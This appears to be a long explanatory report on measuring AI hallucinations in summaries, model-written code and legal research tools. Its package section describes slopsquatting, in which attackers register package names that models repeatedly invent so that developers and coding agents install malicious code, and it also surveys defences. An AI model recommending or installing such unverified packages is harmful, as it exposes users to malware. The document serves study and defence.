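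Long technical texts may be different, because they offer more to reason about. According to the chip manual, if the first start-up method fails, the device tries a second, third and fourth until one works. It would be safe to summarise this by saying that the device tries up to four methods. Adding that it stops if all four fail would sound equally sensible, but the passage doesn't cover that case. A model that works through the procedure step by step seems more likely to reach that case and fill the gap. Vectara's prompt forbids any inferences, while the annotators in 2020 accepted anything that a reader could infer from the article. Some of the extra hallucinations may therefore be reasonable conclusions that the prompt ruled out. Testing this would require running one model on the long articles with reasoning on and off, then reading the summaries that the detector rejected.

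### Could the detector explain the gap?

The measured hallucination rate combines the model's errors with the detector's. Suppose *h* is the true share of summaries that contain hallucinations, *s* is the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*).

Vectara has published figures for its commercial detector's recall (*s*) on summaries from RAGTruth, a public collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations. Version 2.3 of the detector caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries, whatever the length of the source text. If it caught 75.8% in the November test and raised no false alarms, the true hallucination rates would be about 4.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 17.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. If it did raise false alarms, the true rates would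 be lower.

A constant rate of false alarms can't account for the gap between the two Gemini models. The detector flagged 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of them were false alarms. False alarms could explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% flag rate only if they were several times as common on its summaries as on Flash-Lite's.

That could happen if the two models write differently. A detector can easily match a summary to the article when it stays close to the article's wording, but has more difficulty when the summary merges distant passages and rephrases them, as FactCC's results on XSum showed. HHEM is a newer and better detector, but if it has the same weakness, it would penalise the models that rewrite most freely. Only human readers can determine whether this happens.

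### FaithBench and the cases that divide readers

Human readers don't always agree on whether a summary contains a hallucination. FaithBench, a set of model-written summaries that people labelled, has two categories between faithful and hallucinated. "Questionable" covers passages that one reader might call a hallucination and another might not. "Benign" covers additions that the source doesn't support but that most readers would accept, because they follow from common knowledge.

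Suppose an article says that a storm closed the airport in Lisbon, and the summary says that it closed an airport in Portugal's capital. The article never calls Lisbon the capital, but few readers would object, so the label would be benign. If the article says that the airport "hopes to reopen on Friday" and the summary says that it "plans to", readers might disagree about whether the meaning has changed, so the label would be questionable. HHEM has to score both summaries above or below 0.5. Moving either kind of case across that threshold changes a model's hallucination rate even though its summaries stay the same.

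The best detector's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 62%, where guessing would score 50%. FaithBench contains only difficult cases, so detectors should do better on ordinary summaries, most of which are easier to judge. But when the leading models rarely hallucinate, a modest number of difficult cases can decide which model ranks first.

Among the models in FaithBench, GPT-4o hallucinated least often, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vectara's August table lists them at 1.5% and 1.9%, so the human labels and the detector give the same order for at least these two models.

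### FaithJudge and a different ranking

Vectara's researchers have themselves pointed out the limits of automatic detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the original leaderboard and introduces an alternative called FaithJudge, which uses a language model as the judge. For each new summary, the judge's prompt includes hallucinations that human annotators have marked in other models' output from the same source. If several earlier models had confused two companies in an article, for instance, the prompt would include examples of that mistake to check against. The leaderboard built on FaithJudge covers summaries, answers to questions about a passage, and descriptions of structured data.

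The rates are much higher than in the August table, and the models rank in a different order. These eight models appear under matching names on both leaderboards.

| Model | HHEM, August 2025 | FaithJudge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
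| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |

HHEM ranks R1 worst of the eight models, and FaithJudge ranks it best. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.12, but it rises to 0.69 without R1, so the two methods agree fairly well about the other seven. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the leaderboards differ in their texts and tasks as well as their detectors. R1's results still make it harder to use HHEM's rates as evidence against reasoning models. Its summaries averaged 139 words, among the longest in the August table, and FaithJudge, which checks for expected kinds of error, may be less likely than HHEM to flag long, heavily rephrased text. FaithJudge could also be missing errors in R1's summaries, since a judge that looks for familiar mistakes may overlook new ones.

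The difference between the two leaderboards' rates matters as much as the difference between their rankings. GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 1.5% on one and 15.9% on the other. A buyer who saw only the lower figure might decide that the output doesn't need checking.

Vectara also claims, on the leaderboard's code page, that the summarisation rate is a good analogue for how truthful models are overall and a good indicator of their accuracy in RAG systems. The claim about RAG is reasonable up to a point, because a model in a RAG system largely summarises search results. But the leaderboard always supplies the right article, whereas a real search may return the wrong passage or several that conflict. The claim about overall truthfulness is much weaker. In August, o4-mini hallucinated in 4.6% of its summaries, but it answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when it had to rely on memory.

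### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara sells the detector that calculates the rates. It also sells a product that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. High rates for well-known models help to sell these products. Vectara has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was fifth in August with a rate of 0.9% according to Vectara's detector.

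None of this shows that the rates are wrong. Vectara published the method and the prompt, and researchers there developed FaithJudge, which gives different results. But the new leaderboard is harder for outsiders to check than the old one. For the old test, Vectara released the articles and every model's summaries, so anyone could check the detector's judgements. It keeps the new articles private, which is reasonable because developers can train their models on public test articles, or tune them to a particular detector, and get better scores without making the summaries more faithful. Readers therefore have to trust Vectara on its choice of articles and on how accurately HHEM scored the summaries.

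The free version of HHEM is not much help with such a check. In tests on RAGTruth that Vectara ran and published to promote the commercial version, the free one caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries, about half the share that the commercial one caught. Its median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, so it would typically pass them as faithful. Because the two versions differ this much, an outsider who reran the leaderboard with the free one would probably get different rates. An independent team could do better by paying annotators to label a few hundred of the private summaries, including some that HHEM had passed.

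### Omissions and serious errors

A detector of unsupported statements does not detect omissions from a summary. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she has had chest pain for two days, takes a blood thinner and is allergic to penicillin. A model drafts the note for her medical record. "Patient reports two days of chest pain" is faithful, and HHEM should give it a high score, but it omits the drug and the allergy, either of which could affect the next doctor's decision. A second draft includes everything but says the pain began three days ago. It counts as hallucinated, although many doctors would prefer it to the first.

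A model can improve its score by leaving out details, even when they matter to the patient. Every detail it includes might be wrong, so the shortest summary is usually the least likely to contain an error. To evaluate notes like these, a clinician has to check whether the conversation supports each sentence of the note and whether the note contains each important thing the patient said. The hallucination rate needs the number of sentences in the note as its denominator, while the omission rate needs the number of statements in the conversation.

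The clinician also has to record how serious each error is. "The patient has no allergies" and "the patient arrived at ten" may both be false, but only the first could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin to someone allergic to it.

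## Code that calls packages and functions that do not exist

Language models that write code sometimes include commands to install packages that do not exist. A package is a published bundle of reusable code. When a Python programmer types `pip install` followed by a name, the computer downloads the package of that name from PyPI, a public registry. JavaScript programmers do the same with `npm install` and the npm registry. Anyone can look up whether a package exists, whereas careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is faithful.

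### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large count of nonexistent packages in model-written code in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. Fourteen of the models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python. Some prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the rest were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

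It is hard to tell from a program which packages it needs, because code loads modules, and a module can have a different name from its package. For example, `import yaml` loads a module from PyYAML. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They read any install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would be useful. A name counted as hallucinated if it was missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages on 10 January 2024.

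Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones, which people can download and run themselves. The often-quoted figure of one in five is a share of package names rather than of programs, and it mainly describes the open models, which made up 13 of the 16 tested.

When Spracklen and colleagues asked about packages, they told the model to begin its answer with a package name, so it could not reply that the code needed none. This might have inflated the rates of nonexistent packages, but the OpenAI models had similar rates in their install commands, which nobody had asked for. In Python, 3.77% of the packages in GPT-4 Turbo's install commands did not exist, compared with 3.59% of all the packages it named. The differences were larger for the DeepSeek models and went in both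 directions. The smallest had a rate of 27% in install commands and 14% overall, while the largest had 9% and 17%.

### The same false names come back

Invented package names often recur when the same prompt is run again, which suggests that many of them are not random slips. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

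Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Invented packages became only slightly more common in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. The rates then climbed steeply, reaching 31.8% and 8.9% respectively at the maximum of 2. The two open models in this test allowed temperatures up to 5, where they named more invented packages than real ones. A low temperature therefore helps, but it can't remove a false name when that name is the most likely continuation. Settings that discard unlikely tokens didn't help, and the rate rose slightly on average.

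Deleted packages, misspellings and confusion with JavaScript explain only a minority of the invented Python names. Just 0.17% belonged to packages that had once been on PyPI but no longer were. Misspellings explain some cases, since 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real one, but almost half were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had suggested for Python. All 16 models invented Python packages more often when the question or package had become popular in the past year.

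### Models and coding agents in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, checked them against the live registries using two methods per registry, and repeated the check the next day. The table gives the share of package mentions that were hallucinated and the share of answers that contained at least one.

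| Model | Of all package mentions | Of Python mentions | Of all answers | Answers with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on the first measure and first on the third. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't name a package that doesn't exist. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better with more reasoning.

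DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. Whether commercial models have improved is less clear. Churilov describes the best 2026 model as practically level with GPT-4 Turbo, the best 2024 model. But that model's 3.59% rate covers only Python, where the best of the new models had a rate of 4.38%. The two studies also collected names differently, so a gap of less than one percentage point means little. The old prompts may have been in the new models' training data, which would make the new rates too low.

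Testers can miscount invented packages, even though checking whether a package exists is simple. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction came from import statements such as `import yaml`, which had been counted as errors because the module and the package have different names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Counting modules from Python's standard library, which need no installation, as invented packages would raise the measured rate for the paper's eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

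Even the lower of these figures is about five times the rates in the table. The eight models include some very small ones, and almost half of the names that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave did not exist. The improvement in open models evidently doesn't extend to all the small ones that people run on their own computers.

Churilov did not test coding agents, which can also run commands, read error messages and search the web. These abilities should help, because an agent can learn from a failed installation that a package name is wrong. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* reports that, in a test of 100 tasks, agents invented about half as many package names as models without tools, though they still invented one or two on complicated tasks. The sample is small, and TrendAI sells security software. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), a paper about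 attacks on agents, also reports runs without an attack, in which Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands installed hallucinated packages at rates below 3.5%.

### When someone registers the name

An invented package name normally causes an error message and wastes a few minutes. But anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If someone publishes harmful code under a name that models often invent, a developer who follows the model's suggestion will install it. The code can run during installation, and no error message will warn the developer or the agent. The repeated names matter because a name that came up only once would be of little use to an attacker. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the usual term for this, "slopsquatting", to a conversation in April 2025.

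Security researchers have shown that people install packages with invented names. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. The real package is `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the false name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automatic mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so this doesn't mean that 30,000 people were fooled. But according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje*, Alibaba had copied the command for installing the false package into the instructions for one of its projects.

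Another made-up package name, `react-codeshift`, seems to combine the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦* (2026) reports that it appeared in model-written instructions for coding agents and spread to 237 repositories as people copied the instructions. A researcher at Aikido Security registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and the package was then downloaded.

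There is less evidence of actual attacks. In October 2025, Koi Security described a malicious campaign called PhantomRaven and linked its package names to slopsquatting. This suggests that the attackers chose names a model might invent, but it doesn't show how many victims got the names from a model.

Churilov's data give a better idea of how often someone registers an invented name. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 had become real packages about six months later. At least one had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

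All five models invented the same 104 package names, which are under 5% of all invented names but account for 42% of the hallucinated mentions. A malicious package registered under one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, but the list is also short enough for registries to block. PyPI already prohibits some names, although its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names on an earlier list were still open to registration.

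That list was accidentally public for about six months. Outsiders registered its names no more often than comparable unpublished names, but there were so few registrations that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Ways to prevent invented package names

Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies on two small open models. For retrieval, they searched a database of 20,000 popular packages and added the five closest matches to the prompt. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, then had it try again without the ones it had called invalid. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on those of its earlier answers that contained no invented packages. The table shows the share of package names that did not exist.

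| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking did little for CodeLlama because it classified most names as valid, including the false ones. Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most, but it made the code worse. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Fine-tuned DeepSeek produced about 13 fewer invented names per 100 but solved about 26 fewer problems per 100. For most users, that loss outweighs the gain, since a missing package is usually easy to notice.

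Retrieval has continued to reduce package hallucination in later tests. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, it cut the rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Several methods that change how the model picks tokens did not help, and one of them, DoLa, raised the rate to 32.3%.

Developers can also check package names automatically. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a check that runs while the model is writing and is meant to eliminate invented packages. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) presents a checker for models that run on the user's own computer. It first matches module names to packages, which avoids false alarms over imports such as `yaml`, and then examines the package's published details. If a name fails, the program prompts the model again at a higher temperature, and after several failures it passes the task to another model. A higher temperature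 may stop the model from repeating a false name, but it could also introduce new ones.

A registry lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it is the right one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats plain-text tables, and its last release was in 2012. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed. A lookup also fails to catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it. It is safer to install only from a list of approved packages, or at least to check who published the package and how long it has existed.

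### Errors inside the program

A program can use only real packages and still call functions they don't contain. Suppose Marlock's library wants a program that reads overdue fines from a file, puts the largest first and rounds each one to whole pounds, with 50 pence going up. A model might write this:

```python
import json
import marlock_fines                        # 1

def rounded_fines(path):
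    with open(path) as file:
        fines = json.read(file)             # 2
    fines = sorted(fines, descending=True)  # 3
    return [round(f) for f in fines]        # 4: round() rounds halves up
```

The numbered lines contain four kinds of error:

1. The package `marlock_fines` does not exist.
2. The module `json` is real and comes with Python, but it has no function called `read`. The right one is `load`.
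3. The function `sorted` is real, but it has no parameter called `descending`. The right one is `reverse`.
4. The call to `round` is valid, but the comment describes it wrongly. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so a fine of £2.50 becomes £2 instead of £3.

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, with their parameters, that a package or online service offers to other programs. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models get these functions and parameters wrong. The researchers wrote 622 short Python tasks that use cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. Each task stops just before a call that the model has to complete.

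The researchers checked each of the model's calls by trying it on an empty copy of the correct function with the same parameters. A call counted as valid if it had the right name, supplied every required parameter and used only parameters that exist. This method is quick and needs no access to the cloud service, but it doesn't check whether the values are sensible, so a call that deletes the wrong file would pass.

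Jain and colleagues also counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code for training models. GPT-4o made valid calls in 93.66% of tasks with common functions (more than 100 occurrences), but in only 38.58% of tasks with rare ones (ten or fewer). StarCoder2-3B, a much smaller model, scored 84.39% and 11.61%, so the gap between the models was much wider on rare functions. GPT-4o had scored 90.2% on HumanEval, a test of general programming problems, so a high score on such problems is a poor guide to how well a model handles rare functions. Newer models will have seen more examples of these services, but software companies keep releasing new functions, which are rare in training data at first.

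### When documentation makes the code worse

One remedy is to show the model the documentation. Jain and colleagues had the model write a function call, used that call to search for the documentation of similar functions, added the result to the prompt and had the model try again. They set the search to find the right function half the time, to test the effect of an imperfect search. The table shows how often GPT-4o's calls were valid.

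| Functions | No documentation | Documentation for every call | Documentation only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
| Medium | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% |
| Rare | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |
| All tasks | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% |

With documentation for every call, GPT-4o scored about 50% on all three groups, close to how often the search found the right function. It apparently followed whatever documentation it received, even for common functions that it would otherwise have called correctly. This made its calls more faithful to the prompt but less often correct. If a program used only common and rare functions, documentation for every call would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about a fifth of the calls were to common functions. The share is probably much higher in most real programs.

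The last column shows a more selective method. It fetched documentation only if the function in the model's first attempt did not exist, or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. It fetched documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. The method worked because the models were fairly well calibrated on function names, so a low probability was a useful warning. Even so, almost half of GPT-4o's calls to rare functions were invalid.

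A better search would help more. When StarCoder2-3B always received the right function's description and parameter list, it made valid calls in 87.14% of tasks, up from 41.80%. The function's name alone raised the rate only to 52.73%, so the model mainly needed the parameters. Documentation made StarCoder2-3B's calls to common functions worse unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

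### What a lookup, a compiler and a test suite catch

A compiler translates a program into a form that the computer can run. In languages such as Java, it also checks that each function exists and accepts the parameters it receives. Python's compiler would accept all four numbered lines in the library's program, because Python looks up these names only when the program runs. Python programmers can use a separate type checker to find such errors before then. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those expected.

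| Error | Registry lookup | Type checker or strict compiler | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented package | Yes, unless someone has registered the name | Yes, unless someone has installed a package of that name | Yes, unless someone has installed a package of that name |
| 2. Invented function | No | Yes | Yes, if a test runs the line |
| 3. Wrong parameter | No | Yes | Yes, if a test runs the line |
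| 4. Misdescribed behaviour | No | No | Only if a test includes an amount such as £2.50 |

A test suite does not protect against slopsquatting, because a developer has to install a program's packages before running its tests, and a malicious package can do its damage during installation. The package might also do the job the developer wanted, in which case the program would pass every test.

Type checkers have gaps too. Amazon's Python library for its cloud services creates many of its functions while the program runs, so a type checker can't see them without extra files. Jain and colleagues found models getting these kinds of functions wrong.

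Tests can also miss calls to invented functions. To avoid changing real data or paying for a cloud service, developers often test a program against a simple stand-in for the service. If a model writes both, it can give the stand-in the same invented function that the program calls. The tests then pass, but the program fails the first time it contacts the real service.

A false description of a real function is the error most likely to pass every check. If the library's test file contains only fines of £1.20, £2.60 and £3.50, `round` gives the expected result each time. The comment describing `round` is still false, and the next programmer may rely on it elsewhere. A model can make the same mistake when it explains its code, and none of these tools check that explanation.

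### Hallucinations and ordinary bugs

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, detect hallucinations by running the code. They gave 17 models programming problems that came with test inputs and expected outputs, ran each answer on every input, and recorded any crash or wrong result. They also recorded answers that had broken down into repetition or gibberish. If the same pattern of failure appeared often across several models, they treated it as a common hallucination. They sorted these into four groups:

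- In mapping hallucinations, the code mishandles the type or structure of its data, for example by asking for the tenth item in a list of five.
- In naming hallucinations, it uses a variable that the program never defines or a module that doesn't exist.
- In resource hallucinations, it runs out of memory or exceeds a numerical limit.
- In logic hallucinations, it runs but gives the wrong result, or the model's answer breaks down into repetition.

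GPT-4 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, 33.04%, and Gemma-7B the highest, 61.53%. Tian and colleagues built the test from problems on which models had often failed, so a programmer should not expect these rates in everyday work. GPT-4's code tried to load missing modules in only 0.57% of the samples designed to provoke that error, compared with 71.13% for LLaMA-2-7B.

Tian and colleagues define a code hallucination as code that looks plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. This arguably describes most bugs, including those that people write. They reply that hallucination researchers study why a model produced the fault, while researchers of code errors study which rule the code breaks. But a programmer can ask why a colleague made a mistake without calling it a hallucination. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) also uses the word broadly, and finds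 that generated code often conflicts with what the user asked for.

A narrower definition limits hallucinations to false or unsupported statements. Calling `json.read(file)` implies that such a function exists and accepts a file, and the comment about `round` explicitly describes how that function behaves. Both are false claims about software outside the program. A loop that stops one item too early involves no such claim, so it is an ordinary bug. One test is whether the code would be right if the library were different. Adding a suitable `read` function to `json` would make the second numbered line work, but no change to a library would make the loop process its last item.

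Some cases remain unclear. Using a variable that the program never defines conflicts with the rest of the program, much as an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the article being summarised. Code that ignores part of a request is unfaithful to the request, but whether it also makes a false statement may depend on the code's comments or on how the model describes the code.

People also misremember function names, and the repair is the same as for a model's mistake. Separating false claims about a library from ordinary bugs is still useful because they need different remedies. Documentation and lookups can correct a false claim about a library, often before the program runs, while a faulty loop needs a test or a careful reader. Logic and resource failures make up 53% of the samples from Tian and colleagues, and most of these would count as ordinary bugs under the narrower definition of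 hallucination. Their overall rates therefore measure programming ability at least as much as hallucination.

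## Legal research tools that search before they answer

Legal research companies also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which had mixed results for code, to answer lawyers' questions from databases of court decisions and statutes. Several advertised it as a way to avoid hallucinations. Law is a demanding test of that claim, because a court decision can be genuine, relevant and clearly written but no longer be the law.

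### How a question becomes a cited answer

A typical RAG system works in six steps:

1. The software splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because a whole court decision may be too long to compare with a question or to fit in a prompt.
2. It indexes the passages. For each one, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores it with details such as the court and the date.
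3. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and searches for the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems also search for matching words.
4. It ranks the results and keeps the best few.
5. It places these passages in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
6. The model generates the answer, and either the model or another program adds the citations.

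Suppose a lawyer asks, "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the US Supreme Court held that states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus was viable. The court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The standard no longer applies under the US Constitution, and a restriction now needs only a rational basis.

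Every step can go wrong. Splitting may separate a description of the standard from the sentence that says a higher court has rejected it. An embedding reflects a passage's topic but not whether it is still good law. Courts applied *Casey* for thirty years, so the search can find many passages that closely match the question, and a passage from *Dobbs* may rank too low to reach the prompt. The prompt would then contain only outdated law. Even with *Dobbs* in the prompt, the model may misread the passage or repeat what it learned in training, where there was presumably more old text about the standard than new.

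*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers about this standard from two commercial tools. Lexis+ AI treated it as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. *Reynolds* only describes *Casey*, so checking whether *Reynolds* was still valid would not have revealed the error. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake while citing three articles that all discuss the end of *Casey*, one of them with "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title. Its search had found the right material, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model misread the articles or answered from memory.

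A similarity search also tends to return something even when no right answer exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke*. That is a real case, but a different judge wrote the opinion. The search probably found it because the plaintiff's name is William Luther and the word "judge" occurs nine times in about 900 words.

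Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations leaves the claims that most need checking without a reference.

### The questions and the tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Magesh and colleagues tested three of their tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without search. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 too.

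The test had 202 questions. Forty came from an existing legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful-death suit over a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
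| False premise | 22 | Which case says that a pedestrian who blocks sunlight from solar panels can be charged with theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

The researchers preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick ones they had already seen the tools get wrong. They had tried one question beforehand, and they reworded a few during the test to get more factual answers, but leaving out the reworded ones made little difference to the rates.

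The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and judged every answer themselves. As a check, a fourth person labelled 48 answers without seeing the others' labels and agreed with them 85.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). That is good agreement for legal questions, though the labels still differed on roughly one answer in seven.

### Incorrect and misgrounded answers

Magesh and colleagues judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply. It is ungrounded if it gives no source for its main claims. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court settled in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

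| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

This definition requires more than faithfulness to the retrieved passages. Magesh and colleagues count even a perfect summary of an overruled case as hallucinated, because a lawyer needs the tool to find the right source as well as summarise it accurately. They acknowledge that this rule can be harsh, since an overruled case may still give a lawyer a useful place to start.

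Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. It also generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down.

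An invented case is easier to catch, because a search of any legal database will show that it does not exist. The Missouri citation would pass that check, just as a real but unsuitable package passes a registry lookup. A lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the claim to find the error.

### The rates, with and without refusals

The first three columns below show shares of all 202 questions. The GPT-4 figures come from *Trust But Verify*, aiforlawyers' summary of the study. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

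| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4 did, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved this mainly by not giving complete answers. Magesh and colleagues found that when it and Westlaw's tool did answer, neither was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 in the statistical sense. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4 on both measures.

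The comparison may also be slightly unfair to GPT-4. Its instructions included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which the researchers added so that it would make firm claims and cite cases as the legal tools did. This probably led it to abstain less often and make more mistakes. GPT-4 still answered more questions accurately than Westlaw's tool, even though it had no database to search. With only 202 questions, however, the gap of seven percentage points could be due to chance.

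As with summaries, length explains some of the difference in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. At Lexis's rate of error per word, 350-word answers would contain a hallucination about 31% of the time, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often work out the likely cause of an error. The table shows how common each cause was among each tool's hallucinated answers, which can have more than one cause.

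| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or a higher court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant cases and then described them wrongly. For instance, it wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game Second Life. According to the cited passage, the game's maker had announced that it recognised these rights. Better search can't prevent this kind of error, because the tool already has the right text.

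Perhaps surprisingly, the tools were more accurate on questions with a false premise than on the other three types. Lexis+ AI, for example, stated that Congress had changed a deadline assumed in one question. The scoring also helped a little, because for these questions only, a refusal counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

### What the companies had promised

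LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, claimed that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

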